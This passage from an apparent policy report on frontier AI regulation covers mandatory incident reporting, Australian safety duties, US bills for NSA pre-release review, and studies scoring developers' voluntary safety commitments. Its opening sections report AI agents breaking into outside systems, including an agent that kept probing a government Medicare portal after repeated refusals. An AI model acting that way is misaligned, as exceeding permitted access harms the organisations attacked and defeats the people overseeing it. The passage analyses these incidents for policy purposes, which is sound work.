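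The break-ins by Anthropic's models fit his explanation well, since they happened during misconfigured tests. If a company tells a model to attack a simulated target but leaves a route open to the internet, the model may attack a real organisation without any unusual motive. Closing that route would have prevented the harm, whatever the model was inclined to do.

The Medicare case fits less well. The agent was doing research on the open internet, so it needed access to outside websites, but its task did not call for hacking. PM&C describes its behaviour as "mis-aligned activity". Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal repeatedly refused it. On this view, the main problem is that the model treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around, and it might do the same when customers use it.

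But ordinary security practice could have helped here too. OpenAI could have limited the kinds of request the agent could send, or had software alert staff when the agent began probing a government server. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so a released model might behave differently.

Both explanations support compulsory reporting, but of different things. If test environments are to blame, the most useful report describes the set-up error so that other companies can check for it. If the model's conduct is to blame, the report should also cover what the model was trying to do, and developers should report attempts that a barrier stopped. The agent's failed attempt at the health institute would then be worth reporting, even though it did no damage. The Rapid Review allows for both approaches, because its recommendations mention misaligned behaviour and near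 misses as well as cyber incidents.

If known standards would have prevented the break-ins, as Thallam argues, Congress could require developers to follow them. This would protect victims more directly than the reports he proposes, which come after the event. Reports would still help identify which standards developers neglect.

### Legal protection for developers that report

A developer that reports a break-in may give a regulator evidence for fining it. Australia's "limited use" protections already restrict how officials can use some of the information that companies give them about cyber incidents. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended expanding these protections in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the aim is to encourage early and open reporting by limiting later enforcement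 based on what a company volunteers. The law firm notes that the government had accepted the recommendation to explore such protections but did not mention them in its November announcement.

The committee's final report goes further and would protect information that companies are required to disclose. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and penalise companies based on what they found (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

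Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems and the developer reports this within three days. Under the committee's proposal, a regulator could not fine the developer based on the report, but it could still obtain the hospital's server logs and use them to bring a case. The developer would have less reason to leave out embarrassing details, and the hospital could fix the flaw sooner.

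Protection for a developer's report is easiest to justify when the report covers a near miss or a break-in that nobody else has noticed, because officials would otherwise have no information about it. But independent evidence can be hard to find in these cases. Services Australia had logs of the June break-in but apparently didn't notice it until OpenAI wrote to it, and most of the evidence about why an agent acted as it did is on the developer's own computers. If the protection covered those records as well as the report, it could give a careless company near immunity.

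A narrower rule would protect only the report, and only if the company sent it on time. Head Topics says that Australia is expected to give AI companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. If the deadline were a few days, OpenAI would have lost that protection by waiting 29 days.

The government would also have to decide whether the protection extends to criminal cases. A "failure to prevent" offence would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, and a candid incident report is likely to describe some that the company did not take. If prosecutors could use the report, lawyers would probably advise companies to disclose as little as the law allowed.

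## Proposals to make testing and safeguards compulsory

No American, British or Australian law requires developers to submit a new model for government testing and wait for the result before releasing it. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers, and two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to make NSA review compulsory. Neither proposal is law yet. A month earlier, British ministers had announced measures that place much lighter demands on developers.

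### Australia's six duties

Australian policy changed quickly. In December 2025 the government dropped plans for ten mandatory guardrails, under which developers would have had to test their systems and accept third-party assessments, as Johnson (2025) reported. Less than a year later it promised duties on some of the same subjects, this time only for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman lists six. Each company would have to:

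- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly";
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not set the size of the penalties, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies the duties cover, nor has it decided whether directors could also be liable. It plans to pass the legislation containing the duties, called the AI Standards, in 2027. SBS reports that the standards will also make large data centres fund new power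 generation and pay for extra water, so a dispute about electricity could delay the safety rules.

The announcement describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". A law that applied this description literally would stop covering a model once several better ones existed, even though the older model could hack as well as before. A fixed threshold for capability or training computation would avoid this.

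The duty to allow evaluation has a larger gap because, as announced, it does not require evaluation before release or make release depend on the result. The eventual bill may well be stricter, since the government still has to consult on the details.

The duty to maintain security controls during development seems better suited to cases like the Medicare portal, which an experimental model broke into. Australia also has some power over OpenAI, which is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A model from a developer with no Australian business could break into an Australian website just as easily, and that developer might have no obligations to the new regulator.

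### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models", according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

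The reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The voluntary American framework covers only cyber capabilities.

The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend once by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. This is the biggest change from the current arrangement, in which a developer can hear the testers' findings and release the model unchanged. But if the government doesn't finish its review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

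Two of the five questions still lack clear answers. Commerce would largely decide whom the law covers when it writes the regulations, and MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no penalty for a developer that releases a model without waiting. Without the threat of a fine, a court order or some other consequence, a company competing closely with rivals may decide to release its model early.

### One model under the bill

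Suppose the bill is law and a developer gives the NSA complete access to a new model on 1 March 2028. The NSA uses all the time it has, and the developer needs 12 days to make any changes the NSA recommends.

| What happens | Earliest release | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA finishes on time and recommends nothing | 31 March | 30 |
| The NSA finishes on time and recommends changes | 12 April | 42 |
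| The NSA extends its review, then recommends changes | 12 May | 72 |
| The NSA misses its deadline without extending | 31 March | 30 |
| The NSA extends its review and misses the new deadline | 30 April | 60 |

A model that passes its review and a model whose review is unfinished can both reach customers on 31 March, and customers can't tell which is which unless the developer or the NSA announces it. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay by the agency, but it also means that a shortage of testers would lead to releases without a completed review. The regulations would need to start the review period only once the developer has supplied everything, because otherwise a company could gain by handing over its documents late.

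The term "substantial modification" could cause more trouble than the 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If both had needed the longest review, GPT-6.2 Astra would have spent most of those ten weeks under NSA review. A safeguard that the NSA recommended might also count as a substantial modification and trigger another review, which Congress presumably doesn't intend. Commerce could avoid this by exempting changes that only make a model safer, but someone would have to verify that a change qualifies.

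The review would delay defenders such as power companies and software makers only if giving a model to trusted partners counts as release. Otherwise, they could use the model during the review while ordinary customers waited.

### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies on private assessors instead of the NSA. Licensed independent organisations would review "very large" frontier developers and judge whether their safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring are adequate (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A vague framework that can pass an audit under the Illinois law would be more likely to fail this assessment.

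The bill developed one part of a longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. This is ten times CAISI's current budget, though the standards it wrote would still have been voluntary.

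In exchange, the draft proposed a three-year ban on state laws that regulate the development of frontier models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the ban would cover state rules on training, evaluation and the conditions for release. The ban would probably have suspended much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

None of these measures would necessarily have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test and a review before release would have come too late. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the attack by seeking to add containment rules to the bill. Requiring developers to keep models away from other people's networks during tests would address the problem directly.

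Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch bill is meant for use once something has gone wrong. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Lieu argued in his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* that the government needs a clear authority and process for this. The shutdown of Fable 5 supports his argument about process, because Commerce had to stretch export law to achieve it. But the bill would do little about open-weight models.

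Other bills differ mainly in how they decide whom to cover:

- Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or "could be modified" to do so. This suits open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, but it might also take in almost any good programming model.
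- Office of Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* leaves the thresholds to regulations, which may rest on capability or something else.
- Senate bill S. 5601 covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the developers of the models they use spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), suppliers would have to report how they protect their models from theft, recertify this every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours.

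S. 5601 would not require anyone to test a model for hacking skills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, has proposed using government contracts to require such testing as well, by making eligibility conditional on passing a federal review, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

### What Britain asks, and of whom

Most of the measures that Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October are for the British government to carry out. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that three ministers will lead the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. A central monitoring service had already cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The NCSC and AISI will help work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, and a National Cyber Action Plan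 is to follow "soon".

The compulsory measures would come through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan said these would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, and ensuring officials can review serious AI incidents. He did not say that developers would have to do the reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that the duty would fall only on operators of essential services. In that case, a British hospital would have to report a break-in it may not have noticed, but the developer whose agent broke in would not have to report it.

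Developers were asked in the speech to show restraint, for example by not releasing a system they can't control. The October package contains no separate bill on frontier AI, so testing by AISI would remain voluntary.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting will work only if companies monitor their agents while they run. She also warned against heavy-handed regulation. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login software, wanted the government to consider including kill switches in the bill. Both companies sell security products, but Baker's point about monitoring is sound, because most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew what had happened.

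### What developers ask for

OpenAI supports some compulsory rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework built on what the state safety laws have in common, with CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, the company had Illinois's law in mind as a model and wanted the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks. Illinois requires yearly outside audits but no government review before release, so OpenAI could still decide when to release its models even if its proposal were adopted in full.

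OpenAI's plans for cybersecurity ask more of other people than of the company itself. The first of the five pillars in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* is "democratizing cyber defense", which means giving more defenders access to good tools. Two others concern the company's own conduct and call for stronger security around its most capable cyber models, and for visibility and control once they are in use. *Collective cyberdefense* urges every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its worst weaknesses first and replace systems that it can't secure. This advice is sensible and similar to the NCSC's, but it leaves most of the work to potential victims.

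Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 he went further, calling for the whole industry to slow down and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" at every frontier company. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but he said the rest of his plan needed coordination with other companies and governments. The argument for binding everyone is fairly strong, because a company that delays a launch alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

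Critics often object that such rules favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. The June draft partly supports this objection, because its ban on state laws would probably free the largest developers from many of their duties under those laws. The objection is weaker against the proposed duties, because the FRONTIER Act's assessments are for very large developers and S. 5601 applies only where somebody has spent $1 billion. Firms just above a threshold probably have the most to lose, because they would face the same procedures as OpenAI with a fraction of its staff. Compulsory review could help small firms in one respect, since the government would have to publish its regulations, whereas it showed the voluntary framework only to the companies it invited.

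### Whether the NSA could do the job

Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary tests fail when they matter most. A company that has cut corners has more reason to decline than a responsible one, which will probably submit its models anyway. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the June order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth".

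He also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about clearances, because the NSA can compare a model's exploits with flaws and attack methods it knows from secret intelligence, and a private tester can't. He is less convincing on capacity, because the NSA hasn't disclosed how many people it could assign to the work. Thirty days would be enough to run existing tests on a new model, but AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so it probably wouldn't be enough to design new tests for a skill that nobody had expected.

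Australia may have even more trouble finding testers. Information Age reports that the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said laws work only when capable, trusted professionals put them into practice, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Testers outside the United States also depend on the US government for access to American models. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from frontier models before AISI resumed its tests, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the administration blocked them again after Australia's law took effect, an American developer might be unable to obey both governments.

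### Delay, China and open models

Leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests in July. If defenders also had to wait for the model during a 60-day review, they would therefore lose about a quarter to a half of the time in which they have the better tools. If trusted partners had access during the review, the delay would instead lengthen their head start over criminals who rely on the public version.

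Gottheimer said that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" and would help America "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The NSA could not, however, stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. His companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but criminals could still use those models to attack agencies.

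Criminals don't need the newest systems. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage". Reviewing only the most capable models can slow the spread of new hacking skills, but it doesn't address those already widely available.

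The case for compulsory review is strongest for American open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. If Commerce's regulations exempted open models, as the voluntary framework reportedly does, the bill would not cover the releases for which review is most useful.

### The White House and the votes

The White House wants review to stay voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Gottheimer's bill would give the government something close to that authority, subject to a deadline.

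Some people who accept testing also worry about licensing. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, wanted CAISI to do the testing and keep most of it unclassified, because secret testing could turn into a compulsory permit system without a vote. The bill would make the system openly compulsory, so developers could no longer decline, but it would also bind the government to a deadline, which developers didn't have when Commerce restricted Fable 5.

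Earlier attempts to make review compulsory failed. A 2024 Senate bill would have created a review office and banned deploying risky models, but it lapsed (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). Gottheimer's bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so he will probably have to reintroduce it.

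The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump could veto a bill that contradicts his order. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the sponsors would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Lawler is the only Republican whom MeriTalk names as a sponsor.

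## Studies that score companies on their voluntary commitments

As long as government testing depends on developers' consent, it matters whether developers kept their earlier promises. The two best-known sets of promises are those companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several groups of researchers have tried to score companies on these promises or on their general safety practices, mostly from what the companies publish about themselves.

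### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains the September version, in which three commitments matter most for hacking:

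- **Testing.** Companies will have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests should cover hacking skills where relevant.
- **Model security.** Companies will keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, give access only to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
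- **Flaw reporting.** Companies will reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release models weaker than its rivals' without taking on any duties under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

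The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A developer could now argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has replaced some of them, though the text doesn't specify whose regulations count.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Nine had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in the first round, and Cohere and IBM in the second. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025.

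AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments, which repeat the promises on testing, model security and flaw reporting. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

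The Seoul signatories also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The White House text requires disclosure mainly in its commitment on public reporting. A company that does not disclose how it protects its weights may therefore be keeping its White House promise in full, but it complies with the Seoul text only if one of the exceptions applies.

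### How a promise becomes a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They collected documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. A company got one point for each indicator that its documents showed it satisfied. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

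OpenAI's results for the three commitments on hacking show how this worked:

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The system card for OpenAI's o1 model describes it | 1 |
| External red-teaming | OpenAI set up a network of outside experts | 1 |
| Tests of every listed risk | The o1 system card covers them all | 1 |
| Secure environment for weights | OpenAI built secure research environments | 1 |
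| Insider-threat detection | No evidence | 0 |
| Access limited to staff who need it | An internal service controls access | 1 |
| New bounty, contest or prize | OpenAI launched a bug bounty | 1 |
| AI in an existing bug bounty | OpenAI extended the bounty to model issues | 1 |

OpenAI therefore scored 3 out of 3 for testing, 2 out of 3 for model security and 2 out of 2 for flaw reporting. It earned 18 of the 22 points available for the other five commitments, for a total of 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent.

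Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases. The whole team then discussed the remaining cases until they agreed. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the criteria evidently left a lot to judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as the promise to "protect children".

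### The results

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Companies did worse on the three commitments that matter most for hacking:

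| Commitment | Indicator | Companies with the point, out of 16 | Average for the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal red-teaming | 7 | 35% |
| | External red-teaming | 8 | |
| | Tests of every listed risk | 2 | |
| Model security | Secure environment for weights | 5 | 23% |
| | Insider-threat detection | 2 | |
| | Limited access to weights | 4 | |
| Flaw reporting | New bounty, contest or prize | 4 | 34% |
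| | AI in an existing bug bounty | 7 | |

The scoring for external testing is generous. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment was to test all major new models it covered. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk on the White House's list, which includes hacking and models that copy themselves.

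The study gives two averages for model security, 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. They differ because Palantir received all three points by default, since as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models. Without those points, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed about protecting their weights.

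The average score for flaw reporting is probably too low. The White House asked companies to create a new bounty or include AI in an existing one, but the rubric gives a point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta did one of the two and scored 50 per cent, although on a plain reading they kept their promise. If either were enough for full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have received them, and the average would be 50 per cent instead of 34.

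### Disclosure and compliance

A score of zero in the study can mean that a company broke its promise, or just that it did not publish evidence of keeping it. OpenAI may well have had a programme to detect insider threats in 2024 and said nothing about it. Nvidia sells customers a service that detects insider threats, but it got no point because it did not clearly state that it uses the service itself.

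Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that too much openness about security could help thieves. But they point out that each indicator on model security was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without much risk. That seems right for basic facts. A spy learns very little from a company's confirmation that it has an insider-threat programme, but could use details of how the programme works to evade it.

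The scores can also be too high, because the researchers did not check whether companies' claims were true. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point each for sharing information with the government based on the companies' 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, so they counted one promise as evidence that the companies had kept another.

A study that relies on companies' own documents could easily miss a failure to keep a commitment. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide the agreed access.

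The average of 53 per cent is therefore better treated as evidence of how little an outsider could confirm nearly 18 months after the first companies signed, and not as an estimate of how often companies kept their word.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because a company that has published nothing has broken it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three of the original 16 signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the summit. The comparison, which METR has updated several times, quotes the policies on subjects such as when a company would halt development, but it does not test whether companies follow them.

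By December 2025, researchers could grade twelve frameworks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The growth from three to twelve is probably the best sign that the Seoul commitments changed what companies do. But the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 also call for frameworks, so some companies may have written theirs with those rules in mind.

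*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of the twelve companies it assessed a zero for involving internal auditors, who in other dangerous industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. It also criticises the frameworks for discretionary wording, which limits what a regulator can verify, and for promising to fill in details later, which leaves little to assess until the risk has arrived. It concludes that the frameworks may work better for companies' own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

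This study grades the quality of companies' promises, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. A company could score well on the first measure and badly on the second if it wrote an excellent framework and ignored it, or the reverse if it fully followed a vague one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a broader range of conduct. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

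| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
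| Mistral | Not listed | 0.33 | F | F |

Risk assessment is the area most relevant to hacking, because it includes tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties. The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Six of the seven companies scored in both editions did better in 2026, but most of the gains are small and the institute changed some of the indicators between editions.

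The Index also shows a clear broken promise by Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its old name but had no published framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Index urges Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. For these companies, the lack of published material is much stronger evidence of a breach than it was for OpenAI's insider-threat programme.

The companies at the top have backtracked in another way. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no such exception, but it allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why. Saying that its approach has evolved seems a weak defense if a company would now deploy a model whose risks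 it considers intolerable, since the signatories promised not to do that.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that voluntary safety measures began to erode before governments had a lasting alternative. SB 53 was in force by then, but it allows companies to weaken their frameworks.

The Index also has weaknesses. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it took part in the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with campaigners or declining to answer the survey, even if it tests its models well. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

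### Where the scorers agree and differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the top three in both the White House study and the Index. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different order in each, but only one point out of 30 separates them in the White House study. The Index and the framework study both criticize weak auditing.

The scorers disagree more about how good the leading companies are. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83 per cent, while the Index gave it a C. Wang and colleagues awarded a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct undermined it. The Index's experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough and could mark it down for contradictory behaviour. Meta, for example, has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the Index criticises it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

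Rankings change even more when researchers measure transparency alone. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and other universities score what companies disclose about their main models. IBM led the 2025 edition with 95 points out of 100, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. But in the White House study, IBM scored zero for testing, model security and flaw reporting. It seems to be very open about matters that have little to do with hacking, such as training data. The index's average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had added criteria and companies, so some of the fall may not be due to greater secrecy.

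None of these studies can force a company to improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Scores help outsiders observe conduct, but only as far as the companies' documents reveal it. Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares. His ratings are one analyst's judgement, but this one is hard to dispute.

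### What a comparison group would add

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the commitments had any effect, because companies may have promised only what they already did or planned to do. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar explains why the first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suggest that the commitments suited the early signatories' business practices better.

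Researchers could test for this in the chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using a government register of toxic emissions to which plants had to report whether or not their owners were members. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than the other companies did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

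Companies that joined Responsible Care may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But if the researchers had studied only members, they might have credited the programme with improvements happening across the whole industry.

The White House study has no comparison group, because all 16 companies had signed, and no scores from before July 2023. The Index includes two companies that were not original Seoul signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. They average 0.67, while the seven signatories average 1.45. This is very weak evidence that signing helps, because the Index counts signing the Seoul commitments as an indicator, and two companies are far too few for a comparison, especially when both are Chinese and work under different rules. Alibaba Cloud also scores higher than two of the signatories, xAI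 and Mistral.

A better study would need facts that every developer has to report, whether or not it has signed any commitments, such as how many days outsiders had to test each model and how quickly the company fixed the flaws they found. No public register contains these facts, and the anonymised incident summaries that American states will publish are unlikely to provide them.

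## Pre-release promises set against actual releases

Average scores don't show what happened with any single model. For each release, an outsider can ask whether a government body tested the model beforehand, whether the developer published a system card with it, and whether the developer applied the safeguards its own framework required.

A "no" does not always mean that a developer broke a promise. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain whether governments took part in their testing, but they did not agree to let governments test. xAI signed its testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, so releasing a model in 2025 that CAISI had not tested could not have broken it. Publishing system cards is closer to a common promise, because Google and OpenAI both committed to public reporting in 2023.

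### Three disputed releases of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, while claiming the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the lack of a card appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a card would follow when the model was ready for production. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users.

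The model card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, in which it called the model's improvement at hacking significant but not yet dangerous. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and the dates of the tests.

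Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". It also told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. The first statement was therefore accurate but easy to misread, since a reader would probably assume AISI had tested the model before its release.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, which may be why PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concludes that Google violated "the spirit" of its commitment. That conclusion seems fair. The weakest part of Google's defence is the word "experimental", because a company could call any model experimental and postpone its model card indefinitely.

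xAI's case is simpler. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed the deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing the Midas Project. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

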